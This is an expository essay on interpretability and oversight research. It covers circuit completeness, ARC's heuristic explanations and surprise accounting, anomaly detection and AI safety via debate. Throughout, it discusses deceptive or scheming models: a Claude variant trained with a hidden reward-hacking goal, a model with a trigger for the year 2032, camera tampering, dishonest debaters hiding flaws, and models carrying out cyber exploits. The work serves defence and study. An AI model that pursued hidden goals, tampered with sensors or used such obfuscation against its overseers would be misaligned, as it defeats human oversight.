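How serious this is depends on the claim. "The model uses Texas as an intermediate step" is a claim that something exists, so finding it in one small part of the network is enough. "The model has no mechanism for deceiving its users" is a claim about every part of the network, including whatever the error nodes stand for. An auditor who has found one deception circuit can monitor it, but could miss a second one elsewhere. The suggestion of 0.0001% depends on the auditor having found every such circuit.

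Researchers have a formal test for whether a circuit leaves out something important. Let F measure performance on a task, M be the whole model and C the proposed circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of its components,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In other words, damaging the circuit and the whole model in the same way should have about the same effect. If the model copes much better than the circuit, some component outside the circuit must be acting as a backup. A circuit with only 20 components has more than a million such sets, so testing all of them quickly becomes impractical. But the test only requires running the rest of the network, not understanding it, and this is a good partial answer to the objection. It is partial because the result applies to the inputs used in the test, and deception might appear only on unusual ones.

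Reading the connections straight from the weights would avoid that dependence on test inputs, but features share a limited number of internal channels, so a large weight can connect two features that never interact on real text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model to study these interference weights, scoring each weight by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. Discarding unused connections shortens the explanation but may remove one that matters only in rare cases.

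Defenders of short explanations have two main replies. The first is that AI systems can handle most of the explanation. The critic who made the ten-terabyte estimate accepted this as a reasonable plan, but pointed out that a description can be short compared with the network and still be very long. People would also need a reason to trust an AI system's choice of which part to show them.

The second reply is to start from a practical problem and judge an explanation by whether it helps to solve it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that its authors' team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to this approach. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them. It now gives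 more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and tracing the causes of known incidents.

Choosing what to explain is much easier after an incident than during monitoring. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and Lindsey writes that investigations of such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The investigators already know what happened and when, so they can start with the features active at that moment. During monitoring, nobody knows in advance which features a new kind of misbehaviour will involve.

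Anthropic has shown that researchers can find a model's hidden goal without explaining the whole network, even when the model is reluctant to reveal it. Its researchers studied a version of Claude that had been trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that scored its answers. Claude was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features that represented it. However, this model was known to have a hidden goal. Finding nothing in an ordinary model would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how often such searches miss a goal that is there.

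## The view that explanations should be mathematical and checked by machine

People who search a network by hand can read only part of it and may miss what matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, wants algorithms to do the reading instead. It looks for explanations written in a formal language. These explanations could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to follow, but a program would use them to estimate how the network behaves.

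ARC does not want safety to depend on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its reason, given in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), is that people may be unable to understand the structures that matter for safety.

### What the explanation is for

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) uses the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record. The model often predicts an image of a smiling human face, usually because it predicts that a person will be in front of the camera. But the model could also predict the same image because it expects tampering that makes the camera show a face when nobody is there. ARC wants an explanation of the usual case that is too specific to fit the tampering case. A program could then check each new prediction and raise an alarm if the usual explanation did not account for it. ARC calls this mechanistic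 anomaly detection.

A good explanation might also make it possible to estimate the probability of an event too rare to turn up in tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of testing on ordinary inputs would reveal the change. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Seeing it happen would take about 10^18 random runs. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are in fact independent. If they always occur together, the true risk is one in a million.

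Neither use gives anyone a readable account of the model. A reader of Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) asked what an explanation of a chess-playing network would look like. Christiano replied that it should allow a program to predict how often the network wins, using less computation than playing the games. The program would never output that the network was not trying, but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in games where that was so. For a more dangerous model, one could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. Such estimates address specific claims about behaviour, which is what a regulator needs, but they would not teach anyone how the model works.

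### Why ARC does not ask for proofs

Proof already gives mathematicians a formal language that machines can check. In work supported by ARC, researchers have used it to prove how accurate a tiny network is at picking the largest of a few numbers. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks.

A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose someone understands a network's main mechanism but not a thousand small leftover effects, each of which could push the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. Without a proof that they cancel, that person has to assume that all thousand push the same way, for a total of 10. They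 can either lengthen the proof to deal with the leftover effects or settle for a guarantee that may be too weak to use.

Proving that the effects cancel means proving that they have no hidden pattern, which is often very hard. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians widely believe it because they see nothing that would favour one digit over another. ARC wants to formalise this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation starts by assuming there is no structure, adds whatever structure someone has found, and gives a best guess. Unlike a proof, it can be revised when someone finds more structure.

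ARC's *Research update* illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before computing any of them, one can treat each digit as random, with an average of 4.5, and estimate their sum as 90. A correct argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, which is further from the true sum of 78. An argument that the second digit is 4 lowers it to 90 again, and after all twenty arguments the estimate equals the true sum.

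Interpretability researchers often reason like this already. If they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later curve-detecting neuron, they usually accept the connection as an explanation without proving that no third neuron cancels it. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that picks the largest number. The explanation roughly followed one of the proofs but approximated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy.

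A heuristic explanation can be badly wrong if it leaves out important structure. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for such structure, so it needs a way to tell when there is none left to find.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's answer is to score an explanation by adding two numbers:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first number counts the things that must be true of the network for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

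ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has two halves, each receiving all eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine the results, and one produces the half's output. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Every gate is either an AND gate, which outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. NOT gates on some of the wires swap TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

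Someone with no explanation would give each output an even chance of being TRUE. This empty explanation has zero length and leaves 256 bits of surprise, one for each of the 256 outputs.

The final gate is an OR gate. It could equally have been an AND gate, so specifying which one it is takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

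The NOT gates also have a pattern. Each wire in the top half is paired with one in the bottom half, making 15 pairs, including the two wires that enter the final gate. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have fit either description, so noticing the pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, for a total of 16.

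This pattern means that the first eight pairs of wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If an AND gate is paired with an OR gate, their outputs are also opposite, but if both gates are of the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gates, so the explanation treats the two cases as equally likely, and the correlation halves at each level, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final gate's inputs are therefore slightly less likely to both be FALSE, and its chance of outputting TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. That leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits. The total is 107.17 bits, so including the pattern saves only slightly more than the 15 bits it adds to the explanation.

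The last observation is that every AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other. There are seven pairs, so this adds 7 bits. Now the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, and an OR gate with opposite inputs always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

| What the explanation includes | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
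| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC judges whether 23 bits is good by comparing it with the amount of optimisation, meaning how much selection it took to produce the behaviour. A random circuit of this shape would have all 23 features about once in 2^23 (8.4 million) tries. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate, so barring a fluke, there is no further structure to find. When the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, even a look-up table can be good enough, provided that the network has memorised its answers and no other explanation scores lower.

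Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, but its purpose is to explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. The shortest description of the 256 outputs alone would be "always TRUE", which ignores the circuit.

The final explanation is also a proof, unlike the two before it. ARC does not expect a proof in every case. For example, if the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random.

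The example also hints at a difficulty for automatic searches. The pattern of NOT gates makes up 15 of the final 23 bits, but finding it alone lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that works by reducing the total would therefore get almost no signal pointing to the pattern.

### Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

ARC's programme would be hopeless if networks often did remarkable things for no reason. It relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation that would make this unsurprising, even if it fell short of a proof.

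The principle does not apply to coincidences we should expect by chance. In Hilton's example, each possibility takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should occur by chance, and those ten need no reason.

ARC has turned a version of the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which have 3n input bits and 3n output bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. One would expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10^445. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has this property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

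ARC conjectures that some fast checking program can recognise a reason whenever there is one. For every circuit with the property, some piece of advice would make the program accept the circuit, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would work. The advice can be at most polynomially long in the size of the circuit, and ARC thinks it probably needs to be only slightly longer than the circuit. Checking all the inputs directly would take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

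The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a researcher at ARC acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A simpler version about counting triangles in networks of points is true, but for a relatively uninteresting reason. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that ARC believes is false. If the conjecture failed for a substantial reason, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

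### Finding the explanation during training

Even if a short enough explanation exists, someone has to find it. ARC argued in 2022 that a formal definition of an explanation would turn finding one into a search problem, much like training the network.

The simplest hope is that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains. A model with 175 billion parameters might use the words "happy" and "smile" together, and an explanation of that behaviour might need at most 175 billion parameters. If developers found the model by trying parameters at random, they could find the explanation the same way in no more time. Real training changes the model in small steps, so it would have to be possible to keep a good explanation good after each step by changing it no more than the model changed. ARC did not show that this holds, even for a simple local search, which tries small random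 changes and keeps those that help. But ARC thought it very plausible that an argument covering local search would extend to gradient descent, the usual training method.

But ARC also has a counterexample to the claim that explanations are always smaller than models. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A correlation between cells might depend on how one particular pattern of 250 cells behaves. Specifying that pattern could take more bits than the rules, which would make the explanation longer than the model.

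ARC avoids this problem by also counting running time. Small moving patterns called gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if they often arise by chance while the game runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the game should also find them. This led ARC to conjecture that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. In its later *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers it well worth doubling the cost of training to avoid catastrophe.

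ARC had no strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case, and no clear counterexample. It linked the conjecture to whether a program can efficiently distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that only make the cameras show safe people. If no efficient program can, then even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train a detector, and in a sense the model does not "know" that it is tampering. ARC suspects that an argument that such programs exist would probably also show that explanations can be found.

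By 2026, Christiano thought it more likely than not that explaining a behaviour is much harder than producing it, and he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He takes some hope from the fact that mathematicians have explained thousands of surprising phenomena that they found by hand. But gradient descent produces much more complicated behaviour than people do, so this record may be a poor guide to learned systems.

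### What the score might leave out

Counting the final OR gate as 1 bit assumes that the gate could only have been AND or OR, with equal chances. If the designer had chosen among eight equally likely kinds of gate, the same observation would have counted as 3 bits. ARC calls the set of possible alternatives the reference class, and has acknowledged that choosing it is somewhat arbitrary and that it has not resolved the issue.

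The choice of reference class hardly matters in the circuit example. Even if every observation counted for three times as many bits, the full explanation would total 69 bits and still be preferred by a wide margin. The choice matters more when someone decides whether the search is finished by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation, because a convenient reference class could make an incomplete explanation look complete.

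A more serious objection concerns schemes that a network almost never carries out. Suppose ARC scores an explanation by how well it accounts for the network's good performance in training. A hidden scheme contributes nothing to that performance, so the search would not improve the score by using bits to describe it.

A former ARC researcher considers this part of a wider problem. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world, and an explanation of the model should take those facts as given. If the search has to explain every such fact, it will run out of computing power before it reaches anything important. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it may never find the scheme behind the nice behaviour. The researcher knew of no good way to decide what should be taken as given.

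One reply from ARC's side is that training already separates the facts that need explaining from those that can be accepted as basic. As training reduces the model's errors, the model stores some facts outright, while others follow from more general ones. A search for explanations that runs in parallel with training might make the same choices. A scheming model behaves deceptively because of its goals, so the search should not accept its deception as a basic fact. The critic objected that training does not reliably prevent scheming, and that the search would need an extra incentive to explain schemes while ignoring the many other details that are irrelevant to performance. Nobody has shown how to provide that incentive.

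Another idea is to attach a catastrophe detector to the model and explain why the detector so rarely goes off. This would direct the search towards rare disasters, but ARC has no worked-out method for tracing the detector's output back through the model. An ARC researcher eventually agreed that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem of facts learned from data, and that ARC should work on that problem alongside the mathematics.

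In the version of this approach that ARC now prefers, the program that uses an explanation doesn't have to verify it. Confidence would come from a guarantee that the whole method is accurate on average across training runs. ARC considered requiring verification but doesn't expect it to be feasible, because it would multiply the program's running time by a factor proportional to the size of the network. A regulator would then be trusting the method that produced the explanation, since no person or machine would have checked the explanation itself.

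### Results on random and very small networks

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For any network with parameters θ, there should be an explanation π with

|π| ≤ O(|θ|)

which means that the explanation is at most a fixed multiple of the network's length. Using π, a program should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. To prevent π from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the program to do well on many randomly chosen versions of the question.

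*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves more than this for one kind of network. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. The ones in the paper have random weights and no training. The algorithm follows the distribution of values from layer to layer instead of running a network on sample inputs. It tracks statistics called cumulants, which include the averages, how much values vary together, and finer details of the distribution.

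Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers of width n, the algorithm reaches a given small error in time proportional to n, whereas sampling needs time proportional to n². Their proof covers networks whose activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input, is a polynomial. In experiments with a more common activation function and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

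The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Drawing that many samples would usually miss such an event, and guessing zero would be more accurate than estimating the probability by sampling.

These networks were untrained, so the algorithm needed only their weights and no separate explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update an explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. The information needed to make the estimate for these networks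 fits within the length limit, but ARC was still looking for an efficient way to use it.

Fully trained networks have proved difficult to explain even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers fully explained a 10-parameter model that does this for two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. They divided the possible inputs into regions in which the model follows a simple formula, then checked each region. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters took 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions took 4, and finding that they were almost equal in two others took 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the model.

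This method does not extend to larger models because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon take far more bits than the weights. For a model with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and they think they more or less understand the model.

They did not succeed with a model of 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that 5 of its 16 hidden neurons approximately keep track of the largest number so far, sometimes leaving one out, and used the idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in their account grew as they turned to more complicated neurons. They could not use what they knew to produce an estimate of the model's accuracy that competes with sampling, and wrote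 that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

A commenter under Christiano's essay reported calculating this model's accuracy from its weights, using code in a private repository. At the end of August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, and said that sample-free estimates were surprisingly difficult to produce.

### How long the explanations would be

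By ARC's standard, a full explanation of a trained network has about as many bits as the optimisation that produced the network, and the size of the weights is an upper limit on that number. The 10-parameter model's weights take up 160 bits in the usual 16-bit format, so its 40-bit explanation is a quarter as long. As an illustration, if the same ratio held for GPT-3, a person reading day and night would need about 175 years to finish the explanation. The success with random networks suggests that weights without learned structure add nothing to the explanation. In that case, the explanation's length would depend on how much the network has learned, as Lillicrap and Kording argued.

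The researchers in AlgZoo could not find an adequate explanation of any length that avoided an impractical amount of computation. Length was not the obstacle, because 432 numbers fit on a page or two. ARC plans to use more computing power on larger models, and Christiano does not expect it to handle them by leaving out detail. It also plans to abandon any method whose computation grows faster than that of training.

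## The view that a person need check only a small part of a long explanation

ARC would have a program read a long explanation. In the fourth view, a person is still the judge but reads only the part of the explanation that someone disputes.

Suppose a model outputs the claim that a large piece of software is safe to install. The claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The explanation then ends in a million statements, called leaves, that are simple enough to check directly. Checking them all at one leaf a minute would take a person nearly two years without a break. Sampling helps little if only one leaf is false, because the person would have to check 950,000 leaves to have a 95% chance of finding it.

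A second model now looks for mistakes. It disputes one of the top ten subclaims, and the first model defends that subclaim with the ten below it. The second model disputes one of those, and after six steps they reach a single leaf. The judge has seen 60 statements and has to settle only the last one. (The second model may instead object that ten subclaims would not establish the claim above them even if they were all true, in which case the judge settles that step.) If the leaf is true, the objection fails. If the second model was also good at finding flaws and was trying to win, its failure is evidence that the other 999,999 leaves are true.

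Beth Barnes, who had worked on this method at OpenAI, described it in an interview with Filan as verifying properties of a whole tree of claims by looking at one path down it. She added that a single transcript proves little, since the losing side may have missed the best criticism. The method's main purpose is to train models by rewarding them for winning, in the hope that after enough training they will give correct answers from the start.

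### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. That model wins and the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate never covers Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each reply has to answer the last one. It can therefore be short even when the full list of considerations is very long. Debate can also settle a question about a Go position without anyone explaining AlphaGo's scores. Two strong programs play on from that position,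 and a novice counts the points at the end.

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about which questions debate can settle when the judge is an algorithm instead of a person. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that it can solve within that time. If one model proposes answers and the judge checks them, the judge can settle any question in the class NP, whose correct answers are easy to check once found. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range. With a polynomial number of rounds and optimal play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

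Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below 2^40 (about a trillion). She also states how many lie in each half of that range, and the judge checks that the two numbers add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 40 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge tests that number and doesn't need to check the others.

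The theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. For real models and people, the method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

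Under similar assumptions, the judge has remarkably little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge must inspect. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the value of that gate and its two inputs:

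bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a million gates that is about 23 bits, and for a trillion about 43. The six choices in the software example, each among ten options, take about 20 bits, close to the figure for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. Their measure does not include the length of the debate, which can be enormous, or how hard it is for a person to settle the one point in dispute.

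### Background knowledge too long to read

Debate suits knowledge that a model could spell out step by step. Barnes told Filan that debate works badly for another sort of knowledge, such as a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout the training data. A judge could not check such a rule without going through the data.

For such cases, Christiano proposed a method he called learning the prior, now usually called imitative generalisation. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains it with pictures of dogs. In the labelled pictures, every husky happens to be standing on snow. A network trained on them may learn to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of a picture is white, and then fail on huskies standing on grass. A person would find it much more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

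The method uses that judgement. It searches for a body of written background knowledge, z, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to the label y for the picture x if they took z as given. The sum runs over all the labelled pictures. With the signs reversed, the whole expression is the total that minimum description length minimises, except that a person's sense of what is plausible replaces the code for the explanation. Nobody could answer so many questions, so models learn to imitate people's answers during the search. People then use the best z to label new pictures, including the huskies on grass.

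The explanation, z, is meant to contain everything useful that a network would have learned from the data, in a form that people can use, so it could be very long. In his original proposal, Christiano thought z might have to be many orders of magnitude longer than the model that makes predictions from it. A second model would hold z implicitly and produce any particular word of a text trillions of words long on request, so no one would write it out in full. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, a person would need about 8,000 years to read one trillion words.

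Christiano later moved away from this view and said he expected z to be roughly the size of the network's weights. The weights are already a compressed version of the training data, and z only has to be as useful as they are. His main worry was then that z might have to closely resemble the weights, which people cannot read.

Barnes describes a compromise in which z is a network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The notes can be much shorter than a full text because the network does the low-level computation. In Barnes's example, a blind person labelling pictures from written instructions alone would need to calculate edges pixel by pixel, while one with labelled detectors for ears and tails could use those instead. But a note could be wrong and still fit the data. A snow detector labelled as a husky detector would work perfectly on the training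 pictures, so people would have to notice that it receives no information about ears or fur.

People would need help to use z in any of these forms. Christiano suggested a debate in which two models argue about one prediction. Each cites the few passages of z that matter to that prediction, and the judge reads almost nothing else. The method depends on whether the debaters can find a false passage in a text that long.

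### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in the role of the models. The debaters knew a good deal of physics, and the judges, recruited online, knew little. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems along the way. When dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording, for instance, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know what had been said later in the debate. This is possible with a model but not with a person.

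In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they could not solve, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose conclusion both sides know is wrong, but neither side knows which step is wrong.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Fast tests can show that a number has prime factors smaller than itself without finding any of them. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has none, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements is false, but not which. A debater who could reliably identify the false statement each time the range was split further could factor the number, which is believed to be intractable. The honest debater therefore has to guess, and almost every series of guesses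 ends at a true statement.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. The physics questions troubled them more, because they could build such arguments for every problem they had studied. To build one, the debater asserts a substantial subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then repeats the step. After enough steps, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

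Distrusting long arguments that need every step to be right would mean distrusting some honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and had reached more than 20 statements in one and about 30 in the other with less than half of the tree complete. In one of them, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

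If one leaf in a million in the software example is false and the second model cannot tell which, its path down the tree reaches that leaf about once in a million debates. The judge then gains no more from the second model than from checking a leaf at random. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only if a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

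They also explain why an honest expert can struggle to defend a justified belief. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in something, but much less often able to write an argument for it that a layperson could follow at every step. An expert's own reasons may be short because they rely on concepts that took years to learn. Translating those reasons into simple steps makes the argument longer, and the expert may no longer be able to tell by intuition where it goes wrong.

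### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by not using a tree. One model carries out the whole task and writes down every step. A second model reads the record and points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Checking every step takes the second model about as much work as doing the task, so it cannot get lost in the argument.

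For a task of T steps, an honest model needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. The protocol assumes that one of the two models argues honestly and that both can predict human judgements accurately. It also assumes that the complete record is short enough for the models to produce, and that a person with enough time could check all of it.

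The last condition excludes many of the hardest cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that a person can judge may be far too long for a model to write, even if a version that another model can judge is short. In the software example, the first model would have to produce all million leaves. In the ten-terabyte example, it might have to write a large part of the manual.

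Human judgements are also inconsistent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judges whose answers vary. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the first model estimates that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a study, and the second model disputes this, human raters judge whether the study has such a flaw. The first model wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

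This version requires that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K². It still does not depend on the length of the task, but it can be huge. With K = 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. That figure comes from constants chosen for a proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer samples.

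### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploring a single path and changes the second model's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to say which one is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a human judgement decides at the final level. Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error, provided she named the right direction.

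Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way one level down, his error there is about 0.01, and by the sixth level it is about one in a million, which leaves her almost nothing to win. Alice therefore loses when neither side can find the flaw, whereas in ordinary debate Bob lost.

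Each debate needs one human judgement. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she raises. Bob can hold his own with a circuit that may consult Alice's model at every gate. The number of gates grows with

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims at each step, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels, and η is the error the designers allow in the rewards. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion. With two it is only 64, but a tree with a million leaves then needs 20 levels.

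The protocol also assumes stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, the answer to the claim that the subclaims support changes with a probability of at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Flaws in a sixth of all the studies would not reverse the majority, and here ρ is 4. If a claim instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, an error in any one overturns it, and ρ is 10.

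The number of debates needed in training before the rewards become useful is roughly proportional to ρ^d. Over six levels, this is about 4,000 if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than picking leaves at random. Long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs are therefore unsuitable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those parts in a formal language.

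If an argument isn't stable, the protocol still protects against false claims, but Alice may be unable to win with a true one. This protection holds on average over many questions, so the judge can be wrong about a particular one. The first version of the paper had an error in the main theorem's definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Rewinding a single model

Both protocols need two models of similar ability with opposed interests. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this may be unrealistic, and they find the assumption of a truthful debater especially worrying. They ask whether a judge could question one untrusted model instead.

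No method lets a person check only a small part of the explanation for every task. If the result depends on a million human judgements and one wrong answer would change it, the judge has to check all million. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust tasks, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. To make a false result look right, the model must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so a random check has a good chance of catching it. But in their protocols that don't use cryptography, the judge's own computation still grows with the size of the task.

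*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more efficient protocol, in which the judge controls the computer and so can save a model's state and restore it later. The model works through the task and fixes a long encoded record of its steps, but does not send it. The judge asks for one small piece of the record, restores the model to the moment after it fixed the record, and asks for another. Since the model has no memory of the earlier question, it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. This is like questioning identical copies of a suspect in separate rooms.

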